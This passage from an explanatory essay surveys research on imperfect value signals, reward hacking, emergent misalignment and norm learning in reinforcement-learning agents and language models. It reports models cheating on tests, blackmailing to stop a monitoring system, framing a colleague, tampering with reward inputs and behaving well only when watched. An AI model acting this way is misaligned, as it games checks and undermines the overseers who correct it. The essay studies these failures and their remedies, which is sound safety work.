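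Those models learned from written examples, whereas Jose and Stastny studied a model that learned to cheat through reinforcement learning. They gave 103 programming problems with incorrect tests to Llama-3.3-70B, which could pass by quitting before the tests ran or by writing in the expected answers. Models that learned these tricks became more willing to misbehave elsewhere, for example by blackmailing someone to stop a monitoring system from being introduced, or by framing a colleague for a legal violation. Runs in which the model never learned to cheat showed no such increase.

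The best-known mitigation, inoculation prompting, adds an instruction during training that permits or requests the bad conduct, then removes it afterwards. The model can then learn the narrower lesson of behaving this way when told to. In Jose and Stastny's experiment, inoculated models still broke the norm against cheating, but they scored about as well on the misconduct tests as models that had never learned to cheat. Jose and Stastny also cite a replication by Golechha and colleagues that found no measurable benefit in other models.

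After inoculation, a prompt can still bring out the bad conduct. In *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), by Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, models trained this way on flawed code rarely misbehaved by default, but the instruction "You are evil" easily brought the behaviour back, and "You write insecure code" did so to some degree. A separate paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), by Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, reports that inoculation instructions work better if they elicit more of the bad conduct before training, so developers can compare candidate instructions before they train a model.

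Jose and Stastny also tried to protect a model in advance by training it on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented cheating on tests as a helpful way to expose flaws. The model came to describe cheating favourably, even under hostile questioning. But after it learned to cheat, its misconduct scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models without the documents. A model's statements about a norm are therefore poor evidence of how later training will affect its conduct, although this result comes from one model and one training environment.

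Other mitigations act on the model's internal activity. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that removing a set of persona-linked internal directions throughout narrow training cut the share of misaligned answers from 27.7 per cent to zero, while removing the same number of random directions left it at 27.5 per cent. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports a smaller effect from intervening after training. Training on risky financial data had raised a model's misaligned rate from 0 to 40.7 per cent, and steering the model's activity towards honesty lowered that rate only to 24.2 or 20.8 per cent, depending on the method. The two studies used different set-ups, so they don't prove that early intervention is always better.

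Adjusting the pace of learning seems less promising. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried different learning schedules on one narrow dataset and found no strong case of a model that stayed better aligned while fitting the data equally well.

### Remedies for a faulty policy

The most direct remedy for goal misgeneralisation is to include training situations where the intended goal and its proxies require different behaviour. Langosco and colleagues greatly improved their CoinRun agents by placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment and found that varying the coin's position within the last fifth of each level was enough for agents to find it anywhere. For the parcel robot, this would mean training in some buildings where the alcove is in people's way.

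The designer has to know what to vary, but may not have noticed that every training building has solid walls. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested methods that automatically search for informative levels by favouring those with high regret, where the agent's return falls far short of the best achievable. A mouse that always runs to the corner has high regret when the cheese is elsewhere, so it is trained on more of those levels. In the cheese maze, all the regret-based methods produced the right goal when only 1 per cent of the original levels distinguished the two goals, whereas ordinary training failed at that share.

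The search works poorly if separating levels are extremely rare, and fails if there are none and the method can't create them. In the game with keys and chests, one version did worse than ordinary training because its estimate of the best achievable return was wrong. These methods also assume that the reward is correct. If a norm signal is wrong in the unusual situations that the search selects most often, the agent will get extra training on the signal's mistakes.

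Keeping the signal active after deployment can repair a policy that training did not prepare for the shift, as a well-trained ISR did in Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's grids. But it is a poor safeguard against irreversible harm, because the agent may do the harm before it learns to avoid it. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that earned a point for each tree it chopped down, in a forest where trees grew back faster when more were standing. The agent never stopped learning and its reward was correct throughout, yet it felled nearly every tree and then earned almost nothing for a long time before it learned to leave some standing. In a version where regrowth could stop altogether, the forest never recovered.

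Agents may not always need a signal to learn after deployment. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent using a new algorithm kept learning without information about reward in levels where the coin had moved, and came to pursue the coin. The paper tested its own method in a single game.

An agent can also ask for help before it acts. Shah and colleagues suggest keeping many policies that all fit the training data and deferring to a person when the policies disagree. Suppose a robot has one policy that heads for alcoves and another that keeps out of people's way. It would notice the conflict on reaching the alcove with the lift, and could call a member of staff before blocking anyone. But if it acts only when all its policies agree, it may ask constantly, and if it weighs them by how plausible they seemed beforehand, the result depends heavily on those weights. It also won't ask if all its policies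 share the same mistake, and at night, when supervision is absent, there may be nobody to answer.

### Telling the two failures apart

Because further training can repair a norm or ruin it, a designer needs to know whether the policy or the signal has failed. Langosco and colleagues point out a useful difference. An agent with a badly specified reward scores well on that reward while misbehaving, whereas an agent with a misgeneralised goal scores badly. An experiment on the parcel robot could use this as follows:

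1. Freeze the policy when the robot reaches the hospital, and record 1,000 occasions on which it waits for a parcel. Add staged examples of waiting in other places, so that the sample includes conduct the robot doesn't currently choose.
2. Compute the signal's score for every example. Have several people judge, without seeing those scores, whether the robot broke the norm.
3. Resume training with three copies of the robot. All receive the task reward. One also receives the signal, another receives penalties based on human judgements, and the last receives nothing more.

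Suppose the judges find 300 violations among the robot's own waits. If the signal penalised 290 of them, the policy is at fault, but if it penalised only 10, the signal is at fault. The staged examples matter because a well-behaved robot might never enter a gap, and we couldn't then learn from its record how the signal scores gaps.

Resuming training tests the diagnosis:

| Result after training resumes | Likely explanation |
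|---|---|
| Violations fall with the signal and with human judgements | The policy had failed and the signal was right |
| Violations fall only with human judgements | The signal had failed |
| Violations fall with neither | The penalty is too small for the new stakes, or the robot can't do what the norm requires |
| Violations start low and rise only without the signal | The signal was protecting a norm that task training erodes |

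The judges will sometimes disagree, and then there is no settled answer to check the signal against. The designer should also run the training in a simulator or a closed ward, because the copy without a norm reward may learn to block people.

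## What unintended behaviour do imperfect value signals produce?

If the value signal is wrong, further training makes the agent better at unwanted behaviour. Some error is hard to avoid, because no sensor can detect a value such as a patient's comfort. The signal has to measure a proxy, something easier to detect that usually accompanies the value, such as the absence of crying. Training then favours whatever behaviour scores highest, even if it improves the proxy without serving the value.

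### When is a proxy safe to optimise?

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of the problem. Let *J*(π) be the expected discounted reward that a policy π earns. A proxy reward and a true reward are hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

*J*_proxy(π) < *J*_proxy(π′) and *J*_true(π) > *J*_true(π′)

A proxy reward is hackable if switching from some policy π to another policy π′ would increase the proxy reward but decrease the true reward. If no such pair of policies exists, the proxy is unhackable.

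In one example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room is worth 1 point to the owner. A proxy that gives points only for the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms. A proxy that gives points only for the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, provided the robot either always cleans a given room or never does.

That second proxy becomes hackable if the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy has a 50% chance of cleaning the attic each day and never cleans anything else, while another cleans only the kitchen, every day. The attic policy averages 0.5 points a day under both the proxy and the true reward. The kitchen policy gets 0 under the proxy and 1 under the true reward, so the proxy ranks the worse policy higher.

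The main theorem generalises this. If the agent can choose from all policies, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same score. The proof assumes a finite number of states and actions, and a reward that doesn't depend on the agent's history. The result still holds when considering only policies that score nearly the best under the proxy. It no longer holds if the agent is restricted to a finite list of policies, because a useful unhackable proxy then always exists.

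The theorem proves that a harmful change of policy exists, but not that training will find it. The definition also counts policies that do great good while scoring badly on the proxy, such as a robot that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes, which Skalse and colleagues consider very unlikely. A norm signal still needs testing, even if it looks like a harmless simplification.

### A care robot that leaves the room

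Suppose a designer penalises a care robot 10 points for each cry of distress it hears, and a patient is about to cry. The robot loses 4 points for the effort of helping, or 1 point for the effort of leaving the room. It hears no cry in either case, so helping scores −4 and leaving scores −1. Standing by scores −10, so the robot leaves.

Raising the penalty to 100 changes nothing, because a robot that has left the room never incurs it. The table shows four fixes that make helping score higher than leaving. In the fourth, the patient's measured distress starts at 10.

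| Repair | Leave | Help | What it newly invites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charge an extra 5 for leaving | −6 | −4 | Switching off its own microphone for 1 point, or staying when it should fetch a nurse |
| Count cries with a microphone in the room | −11 | −4 | Covering that microphone for 1 point |
| Replace the penalty with 6 points for each time it calms a patient | −1 | 2 | Frightening the patient for 1 point and calming them again, which earns 1 point per cycle |
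| Pay for each point by which distress falls and charge the same for each point it rises | −1 | 6 | Resetting the distress monitor for 1 point, which earns 9 |

The room microphone is a better repair than the penalty for leaving, because it lets the robot be scored on what happens to the patient wherever the robot is. The last repair also removes the incentive to frighten people, since the penalty for the rise in distress cancels the reward for the fall. But both depend on a device that the robot may be able to reach. The designer could penalise tampering, but only after anticipating it.

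### Exploiting the proxy

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained agents on nine deliberately flawed rewards. In one simulation, the agent controlled a car joining a busy highway. The true goal was to shorten everyone's journey, but the agent was rewarded for a high average speed. Agents with small neural networks merged, which slowed the other cars slightly. Agents with larger networks stopped the car on the slip road and left it there. Average speed rose because the many cars on the highway no longer had to brake. But the average journey took longer, because the passengers on the slip road never reached their destination.

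Pan and colleagues sort such flaws into three types, which also apply to the parcel robot. A reward can weight the right things wrongly, such as by penalising blocked doorways too little. It can use the wrong measure, such as complaints instead of obstructions. It can also cover too small an area, such as only the floors that have cameras.

Even a designer who measures the right thing must decide how many points to assign to it. Rigley, Chapman and colleagues (2025), in *ME*, had a programmer write five reward functions for a simulated drone crossing a game reserve. Each penalised the drone by 10 or 50 points for scaring animals away, but the drone often disturbed them anyway, and the results varied with the point values and the map. When the researchers computed the reward from a mathematical model of predators and prey, the drone disturbed no wildlife on any of the five maps. The comparison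 somewhat favours the model, because the modelled reward penalised changes in wildlife dynamics, which were also one of the two measures of success.

### Tampering with the signal's inputs

An agent can also raise its score by interfering with what the signal measures. Researchers often treat such tampering as a special case of reward hacking. In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) tested this tampering with an agent that had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The agent had three internal needs, for seeing new things, picking things up and opening doors. These needs grew over time, and the agent earned reward by relieving them. In some runs, it also had an action that reset all three needs to zero.

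| Reward in the key-and-door task | Runs that learned the task |
|---|---|
| Task reward only | 11 of 20 |
| Task reward and needs | 20 of 20 |
| Task reward and needs, with the reset action | 1 of 20 |

The needs helped the agent learn until it could satisfy them directly, after which they were worse than no signal. Across all the settings Metoyer tried in this task, agents succeeded in 71 of 80 runs without the reset action and 2 of 80 with it. In a second task, they succeeded in all 20 runs without the action and none of the 20 with it.

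The failed agents kept their needs low and collected 93 to 96 per cent of the maximum possible reward from the internal signal. A designer who monitored only that signal would have thought they were doing well. Detecting tampering requires a separate measure of the agent's conduct.

### Paralysis

A penalty that is too strong can stop an agent from doing anything useful. Suppose the care robot can no longer leave, and there is a 2 per cent risk that it will hurt the patient while helping. If hurting a patient costs *P* points, helping scores −4 − 0.02*P* on average, while standing by still scores −10. A cautious designer could easily set *P* above 300, and the robot would then score highest by letting the patient cry.

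Peter Vamplew and colleagues encountered a similar problem in agents that had to satisfy a safety threshold before pursuing their task. Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2022) report in *Using soft maximin for risk averse multi-objective decision-making* that these agents sometimes stopped taking useful actions during learning when the risk of crossing the threshold was too high. Ranking a norm above the task prevents rising task rewards from outweighing the norm, but it can leave the agent with no acceptable way to do the task.

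### Neglect of values nobody listed

A signal can cause harm by omitting something important, even if it measures everything else correctly. In another of Pan and colleagues' simulations, the agent set a city's social-distancing rules during the COVID-19 pandemic. The true reward covered health, the economy and political cost, but the agent's reward left out political cost. The agent with a larger network tightened the rules earlier, before there were obvious signs of infection. This kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low, but the researchers judged that tightening the rules so early could cause public unrest.

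Some readers may think the larger agent's policy was better. Whether it counts as a failure depends on how much weight political cost deserves, and the researchers had to choose that weight when they wrote the true reward.

According to Skalse and colleagues, Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell (2020) proved more generally that optimising a reward that omits some relevant features can make the true reward arbitrarily low. The proof assumes that each further gain in a feature matters less and requires giving up more of the others. An agent may then keep sacrificing the omitted features for ever smaller gains in the ones the reward includes.

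### Conflict between several signals

An agent with several signals may pursue one and neglect the rest. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) asked two small language models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, to keep two quantities near their targets for 100 steps. The models received a separate score for each quantity. Adding to a quantity earned 1 point per unit, but when the quantity was more than 10 units from its target, the model lost 10 points per step for every unit of the distance. For example, if a quantity was 20 units above its target, adding 5 more earned 5 points but raised the penalty from 200 to 250 points per step.

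The models often behaved sensibly for tens of steps, then began to keep increasing one quantity and ignore the other, which lost them points. Some runs succeeded throughout. The desired behaviour also scored highest, so the models that failed were not simply gaming the scores. The models date from 2024 and only read the scores as text, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if an agent were trained on several such signals.

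### Do more capable agents exploit flaws more?

Pan and colleagues found in 2022 that enlarging agents' networks tended to raise the proxy reward, the flawed measure the agents were trained on, and lower the true reward. True reward fell with five of the nine proxies, and in four of those cases the agent's behaviour changed abruptly at a certain network size. But in a game that rewarded the agent for staying alive while shooting as little as possible, larger networks generally improved the true score too, because the agents flew better.

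Recent tests of language models show no simple relationship between capability and taking illegitimate shortcuts. The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) measured how often models took such shortcuts when using software tools. The rate was 13.9 per cent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, 0.9 per cent for GPT-4o and zero for Claude Opus 4.5, which completed more of the tasks than GPT-4o. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, notes that the rate was 0.6 per cent for DeepSeek-V3, a closely related model without R1-Zero's reinforcement learning. This suggests that the kind of training can matter more than capability, although the survey warns against drawing general conclusions about model size from such comparisons.

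In *SpecBench* (2026), coding agents could see one set of tests while another stayed hidden. Nearly all did well on the visible tests, but weaker models scored much lower on the hidden ones. Stronger models had a smaller gap, though none eliminated it. Some of the gap may come from weak models writing poor software rather than exploiting the visible tests.

An agent also needs some ability to find a flaw before it can exploit it. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) tested whether models could predict what a flawed evaluator would accept. A model with 1.5 billion parameters showed little of this ability and exploited the evaluator at a rate of only 0.08. In that environment, visible hacking appeared only in models that had learned to predict the evaluator.

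A capable model can often find both the honest solution and the shortcut, so the difficulty of the task may influence which one it uses. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) reports that hacking increased with difficulty for most of the five models tested. Models that kept their memory from one game to the next also tended to hack again once they had started. *EvilGenie* (2025) found less hacking in Anthropic's more capable reasoning models, but could not rule out that hacking had merely moved to harder tasks. A falling hacking rate on a fixed set of tasks therefore doesn't prove that a model will behave better on tasks at the limit of its ability.

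The older and newer studies also tested different things. Pan and colleagues trained each agent on the flawed reward, while the benchmarks mostly test finished models whose developers may have trained them not to cheat. An agent that keeps learning from a flawed value signal is more like the 2022 agents, so the low rates of cheating in some recent models offer only limited reassurance about how it would behave.

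### Signals that stop paying

One proposed remedy is a homeostatic signal, which rewards the agent for meeting a need and stops paying once the need is met. An online essay, *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential*, argues that such goals are safer because they have an optimal range and going beyond it is harmful. Metoyer's signal works this way. Each need *h* lies between 0 and 1, and the agent's overall drive is the sum of the squared needs:

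*D* = *h*₁² + *h*₂² + *h*₃²

reward = *D*(before the step) − *D*(after the step)

Each need starts at 0.5, so the drive starts at 3 × 0.25 = 0.75. Without discounting, the rewards over a run add up to the starting drive minus the final drive, because the intermediate drive values cancel. The agent therefore can't earn more than 0.75 from the signal, however often it creates a need and relieves it. Metoyer proves that the same limit holds with discounting.

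The cancellation also weakens the signal's ability to enforce a norm, much as it does for a shaping term. Without discounting, a care robot that ignored a patient's need all day and met it at the last moment would receive as much total reward as one that helped at once. With γ at 0.99, discounting adds a penalty of only about 1 per cent of the remaining drive at each step. A designer who wants prompt help should penalise the robot directly for every step on which a need remains unmet.

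The cap did not prevent the failures with the reset action, even though the best policy would have completed the task. In 200 sampled layouts of the key-and-door task, Metoyer found a route that solved the task with a total reward of at least 1.46, using the reset once or twice. The trained agents earned only about 0.7, chose their actions almost at random and never learned the task properly. Limiting the reward from an exploit therefore doesn't guarantee that an agent will learn a better policy.

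Penalising each reset worked if the penalty was large enough. Agents learned the task in 3 of 20 runs with a penalty of 0.01 and in all 20 with a penalty of 0.1. In a smaller version of the problem, the best policy stopped using the reset when the penalty rose above about 0.011, which is another penalty threshold. To set the penalty, the designer has to know that the reset exists and be able to detect its use.

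Even without a reset action, some agents learned to pick up and drop the key over and over. This happened in 18 of 20 runs when needs grew quickly, but in none when they grew slowly. In the agents examined in detail, the repetition kept one need low while the other two stayed near their maximum, and it lost reward overall. Metoyer expected the same behaviour in the second task, but it appeared only briefly during training. The experiments show that bounded signals can fail, but they cover only two small grid worlds and one learning algorithm, so they don't establish how often this happens.

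In the discussion of the essay on homeostasis, one reader raised the more basic objection that an agent could satisfy all its needs and still build another agent that pursues some goal without limit. The reply called this plausible and described homeostasis as necessary but not sufficient.

### Making large losses count for more

A designer with several value signals can combine them so that a large gain in one doesn't easily make up for a large loss in another. Smith and colleagues do this by transforming each value *x* before adding them up:

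*f*(*x*) = ln(*x* + 1) if *x* is positive, and 1 − e^(−*x*) otherwise

Under the transformation, each extra unit of gain adds less than the one before, while each extra unit of loss subtracts more. Suppose one action scores 6 on the task and −2 on a norm, and another scores 1 on both. With a plain sum, the agent chooses the first action, by 4 to 2. After the transformation, the first scores about 1.95 − 6.39 = −4.44 and the second about 1.39, so the agent chooses the second. It would prefer the first only if that action's task score rose from 6 to about 2,380.

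In tests on small grid worlds, this method learned faster than Vamplew and colleagues' threshold method on three of four tasks and performed equally well after learning. It was also relatively robust to changes in the scale of the rewards, which matters if the stakes rise in a new environment.

The transformation makes false alarms more damaging, though. If a faulty sensor reports −5 for a norm that nobody has broken, the transformed score is about −147, and the agent may do almost anything to avoid that reading. The method also does not protect a value that has no signal.

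### Planning for several possible rewards

An agent that is unsure what its designer wants can consider several possible rewards and choose the policy whose worst result is best:

best policy = argmax over π of min over *r* of *J*_*r*(π)

*Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this approach, which researchers call reward-robust reinforcement learning. The table applies it to the care robot, with three guesses about what the designer wanted.

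| Action | No cries near the robot | No distress, wherever the robot is | No distress, and the patient hates being touched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave | −1 | −11 | −11 |
| Help | −4 | −4 | −14 |
| Stand by | −10 | −10 | −10 |

If the robot considers only the first two guesses, its worst result is −11 for leaving, −4 for helping and −10 for standing by, so it helps. The remedy works here because one of the guesses captures what the designer cares about. With the third guess included, helping could score −14, so the robot stands by. Adding guesses makes it more likely that one of them is right, but also more likely that every useful action looks bad under at least one.

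The essay *Minimax as an approach to reduced impact AI* proposes the same rule for keeping an AI system's effects small. A commenter points out that if one possible goal is much harder to advance than the others, the system will devote most of its resources to that goal.

One remedy is to treat the written reward as evidence of what the designer wanted instead of as the goal itself. There is little experimental evidence that this works. Pan and colleagues credit Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) with using it to reduce reward hacking caused by an incorrect sensor reading in a 10-by-10 grid world.

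### Human correction

A person can also penalise bad conduct that the signal misses. Suppose a nurse checks a share *q* of the care robot's departures and deducts 20 points whenever it has abandoned a patient. Leaving then scores −1 − 20*q* on average, so helping becomes the better choice once the nurse checks more than 15 per cent of departures. This works only if the robot can't tell when the nurse will check. Otherwise, it may learn to help only when she is watching.

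The agent may also influence the person's judgement. *AI Alignment* (2023), a survey, warns that a system could produce answers that people find hard to understand and judge, so that their feedback no longer corrects it. The care robot might similarly learn to carry a tray when it leaves the room, because nurses then assume it is on an errand.

Telling the agent to behave well takes fewer resources than supervising it but is less reliable. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, instructions to obey the rules reduced hacking but did not eliminate it.

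Skalse and colleagues recommend using learned rewards only to train a policy in a safe, controlled setting, then validating that policy before deployment. This gives people a chance to find flaws before they do harm, but it gives up the continued training that an intrinsic value signal is meant to provide. If training continues, the earlier validation may no longer apply. Pan and colleagues observed abrupt changes in behaviour with little warning, so even if a small robot merges safely into traffic, a larger version may not. They suggest comparing new policies with a trusted one to detect unusual behaviour.

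## What should happen when the norms themselves change?

A fixed value signal goes out of date when people's norms change, for example when the building manager decides that the robot should hold a door open. If the signal can change, whatever changes it might also move it away from any norm people endorse.

The robot can't easily tell when to update, because staff stop penalising it for standing in the doorway both when they go home for the night and when they change their minds.

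A signal can even be out of date when it is first used. *The seven troubles with norm-compliant robots* raises this problem about classifiers that learn norms from children's stories, such as the one Al Nahian and colleagues trained. A classifier trained on stories from 10 or 20 years ago may learn parenting norms that have since gone out of fashion.

### Rewards that rewrite themselves

One option is to let agents adjust their own rewards. *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment* (Bailey, 2025) tests this on simulated creatures called Ents, which eat, reproduce and die in a small three-dimensional world. All the Ents share one policy, which keeps learning. Their reward has seven weighted parts, including food, offspring, pain and coins collected. The weight of pain is fixed, but the weights of the other six can change.

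Each Ent inherits its mother's coefficients, along with an expectation of how much reward each part will have brought by a given age. When an Ent becomes a mother, the algorithm compares her experience with that expectation:

- If she has earned more than expected from some part, her child inherits a slightly higher coefficient and expectation for it.
- If she has earned less, the child inherits slightly lower ones.

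Rewards evolved before deployment stay fixed afterwards, but the Ents' rewards keep changing while the population lives. If the population dies out, it gets no second chance. The update rule doesn't favour good behaviour. For example, an Ent that collects an unusual number of useless coins passes on a stronger taste for them. Selection corrects this, because heavy collectors have less time to eat and mate and so have fewer offspring.

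Coins initially had a coefficient of 0.3, the same as food, although they gave the Ents no benefit. A steady supply of up to 30 coins every 10 seconds was harmless, while 50 or more always wiped out the population. Bailey then raised the supply gradually from 10 to well past the fatal level, at two speeds.

| What could change | Populations surviving a slow rise | Populations surviving a fast rise |
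|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Policy | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Policy and reward | 8 of 10 | 10 of 12 |
| Policy, reward and inherited body traits | 9 of 12 | 0 of 12 |

Learning alone delayed the collapse, but the Ents were still being rewarded for collecting coins. When the reward could change, the coin coefficient fell to about 0.03 or 0.04 in the surviving populations, and the Ents left many coins on the ground.

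They also responded to new kinds of object. When Bailey turned the coins into "vitamins" that gave energy and made reproduction more likely, the coefficient rose to its maximum of 1. When he made them mildly poisonous and increased the supply slowly, the coefficient fell to about 0.01 and 9 of 12 populations survived. With a stronger poison and a faster increase, all 12 died out. In another test, Ents that had never seen coins or vitamins ignored the coins and learned to collect the vitamins. The algorithm can't add a new part to the reward, but this worked because the reward already contained a coefficient for such objects, set near zero.

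Bailey studied adaptation rather than norms, and the experiment shows why the two differ. Collecting coins took time and didn't benefit the collector, so the reward for it faded. Keeping out of doorways also takes time and benefits only other people, so the parcel robot's doorway penalty would probably fade too if a company kept copying the robots that delivered the most. The company could hold that penalty fixed, as Bailey did with pain, but then the penalty couldn't change when the norm did.

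The Ents also gave up coins only while collecting them put them at a disadvantage. Under the slow rise, populations whose bodies could evolve became smaller and shorter-lived, and eventually collected coins about as fast as new ones appeared. Inspecting the coefficients might not reveal what a population was pursuing, either. For example, Bailey suggests that a high reward for eating might actually help a species by starving a competitor that would otherwise take its space.

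### Learning norms from a community's sanctions

An agent could instead follow the people around it by watching what they punish. Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021), in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, built agents that do this for one another. Every agent learns of each occasion when one agent could have punished another, and whether it did. From these records, each agent trains its own classifier to predict what the group disapproves of. It then receives an extra reward when it punishes someone:

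- +α if the classifier puts the probability of disapproval at 0.5 or more
- −β if the classifier puts it below 0.5

In most experiments, β was twice α. This signal rewards an agent for enforcing the norm but not for following it. Agents comply because others punish them, so their compliance may not last if enforcement stops. The ISR, which learned from a single caregiver, scored the agent's own conduct.

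The agents played two games in which they had to share work and agree on which work to do. In one, they planted red, green or blue berries, and each colour grew faster the more of it there was. Half the agents got double reward for red berries and the other half for green. In the other, apples grew only if the agents concentrated on cleaning one of two kinds of pollution. Agents could zap each other, and an agent zapped twice in quick succession lost 10 points. Each agent's colour showed what work it had done last, or that it had been eating instead.

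Groups with the classifier were more likely to settle on one berry or one kind of pollution, and they earned more reward in both games, even after subtracting what they lost through punishment. They punished at least as often as groups without it, so the gain must have come from punishing different behavior. But some groups settled on blue berries, which no agent preferred. If agents happened to plant blue early on and punished those who didn't work, the classifiers learned that pattern and reinforced it.

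To keep these norms stable, the researchers had to stop training the classifiers partway through the agents' training. When the classifiers kept learning in the pollution game, the group's reward rose early and then fell quickly. Vinitsky and colleagues weren't certain why, but suggest two explanations. Agents may have kept punishing useful work by accident, which trained the classifiers to label it as disapproved. Or the norm may have worked so well that agents stopped breaking it, leaving the classifiers without examples of violations, so they stopped recognizing them.

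The second explanation would be a serious problem for any norm learned from sanctions, because agents that learn to comply stop producing the violations that keep the norm in memory. A designer could store old violations and keep training on them, but would then have to decide when they no longer represent what people want. Freezing the classifier would prevent it from forgetting, but the signal would again be fixed and couldn't adapt when the norms change.

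### Should an update remove pointless rules?

*Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2020) gives managers a reason to hesitate before deleting a robot's norms that seem to serve no purpose. The agents in the study ate berries of 24 colours, each berry worth 4 points. One colour was poisonous, but the poison took effect only after 100 steps, reducing the value of every later berry to 1 point. This delay made it very hard to work out which berry had caused the loss.

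In some groups, eating the poisonous berry gave the agent a mark that others could see. When a marked agent was punished, it lost 35 points and the punisher gained 15. An unmarked agent also lost 35 when punished, but the punisher lost 20. A third set of groups also had a "silly rule", which marked agents for eating berries of one harmless colour.

Agents never learned to avoid the poison without a taboo. They avoided it better with both taboos than with the useful one alone. The second taboo gave them more violations to practise on, and finding and punishing a marked agent took the same skill for either berry. Some groups with one taboo later went back to punishing the innocent, while groups with two did not.

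The silly rule raised the group's total reward only in the middle of training, since the group lost a net 20 points with each correct punishment. The environment supplied the rules and rewarded the agents for enforcing them, so the experiment doesn't show how a community would choose or change its norms.

*Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (2018) reaches a related result with a different model. Groups with many silly rules that imposed little burden were less likely to collapse after their members wrongly came to doubt that others would enforce the rules. A pointless rule may therefore help people see whether a community still enforces its important ones. This result supports testing the effects of deleting a rule, but only weakly supports keeping a rule that burdens somebody.

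### When the community's norms are bad

An agent that learns from sanctions has no independent way to judge whether they are right. Suppose office staff complain when the robot blocks a manager but never when it blocks a cleaner. Vinitsky and colleagues' method counts every missed opportunity to punish as approval, so the robot would learn that blocking cleaners is acceptable. If staff also complained about robots that made a manager wait for a cleaner, the robot would earn reward for penalising those robots too.

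The method can treat conduct as disapproved even when most encounters involving it go unpunished. During training, the researchers gave punished and unpunished encounters equal total weight, so an ideally trained classifier predicts disapproval of any conduct that the group punishes more often than average. If the group punishes 2 per cent of all encounters and 3 per cent of those involving some particular conduct, the classifier's output for that conduct is about 0.6. The agent then earns α for punishing it, although 97 per cent of such encounters passed without punishment. A few harsh punishers could therefore set the norm for everyone. The 0.6 figure follows from the training formula, and the researchers did not report it.

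Vinitsky and colleagues acknowledge that their agents might settle on harmful or deeply unfair norms. They regard this as an advantage for social scientists who want to model how such norms arise. A company deploying robots would need some limit that local sanctions cannot change, such as a ban on treating people worse because of their job. But a fixed limit can also be wrong, and the people who write it may share the community's prejudices.

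### Keeping norms where people can edit them

If a norm exists as text outside the policy, people can read it and change it deliberately. Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, a doctoral thesis, proposes a design of this kind called π-NoCCHIO. Pinocchio stands for an agent that pursues reward without regard for norms, and Jiminy Cricket for the advisers who judge its conduct. The design extends Neufeld's work and has four main steps:

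1. The system describes the current situation as a set of facts, such as "the robot is in a doorway".
2. Advisers representing different stakeholders, such as the user, the manufacturer and the police, give arguments for or against applying each norm.
3. A reasoning program works out which arguments survive the objections to them, and so whether the agent has broken a norm that applies.
4. The system turns this verdict into a number and uses it to train the agent, which also learns its task by ordinary reinforcement learning.

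The manager's new policy that the robot may stand in this door would be an exception to the rule about doorways. Someone could then add an exception to that exception for when the fire alarm is ringing. The thesis also presents an algorithm that extracts exceptions from records of behaviour, which saves people from writing them all by hand. But if staff have always ignored the rule for cleaners, the algorithm might extract that as an exception too, so somebody should review the results.

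Exceptions also let an agent cheat by making a norm stop applying instead of complying with it, which Alcaraz calls norm avoidance. For example, a robot that is allowed to block a doorway only when somebody asks it to hold the door could learn to pester people until they ask. Alcaraz argues that writing norms more carefully is not enough, because designers have often missed flaws in their computer systems. The thesis proposes ways to reduce norm avoidance and tests them in small artificial environments.

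### What must be retrained after an edit?

Changing the text of a norm changes the next verdict, but the policy still reflects the old ones. Different parts of the system need different further work.

| Part of the robot | What it needs after the edit |
|---|---|
| Written norm | No training |
| Detector of facts | Training only if the new norm mentions something it can't recognise |
| Estimates of future penalties | Relearning, because they predict penalties under the old norm |
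| Estimates of future task reward | Some relearning, because the robot will act differently later on |

An agent can take much longer to adjust to the repeal of a prohibition than to a new one. Suppose each wait moves the robot's estimate for that place a tenth of the way towards its true value, and the robot tries a place it doesn't prefer on 1 per cent of its waits. If the manager forbids a doorway the robot currently uses, the estimate for the doorway falls from 6.56 towards 4.56. It drops below the alcove's 5.31 after 10 waits, which the robot makes one after another because it still prefers the doorway.

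If the manager instead lifts the penalty, the estimate starts at 4.56 and takes 5 waits in the doorway to pass 5.31. But the robot is avoiding the doorway, so it needs about 500 waits in total to make 5 there. A robot that never explores would keep obeying the repealed rule indefinitely. The manager could speed up the relearning by staging visits to the doorway or by retraining the robot in a simulator.

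A supervisor program that blocks forbidden actions can enforce a new prohibition immediately. But in Neufeld's Pac-Man tests, agents that hadn't trained with the norm played much worse under such a program, so it works best as a temporary measure while the agent learns the new norm. It also can't make the agent use a new permission, since it only removes actions.

To update a learned signal such as an ISR, its owner has to collect new approval and disapproval and train it further, because it contains no written rule to edit. This training may alter its scores for norms that haven't changed, so after any update the owner should test the robot on the old norms as well as the new one.

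### Changing a robot's purpose

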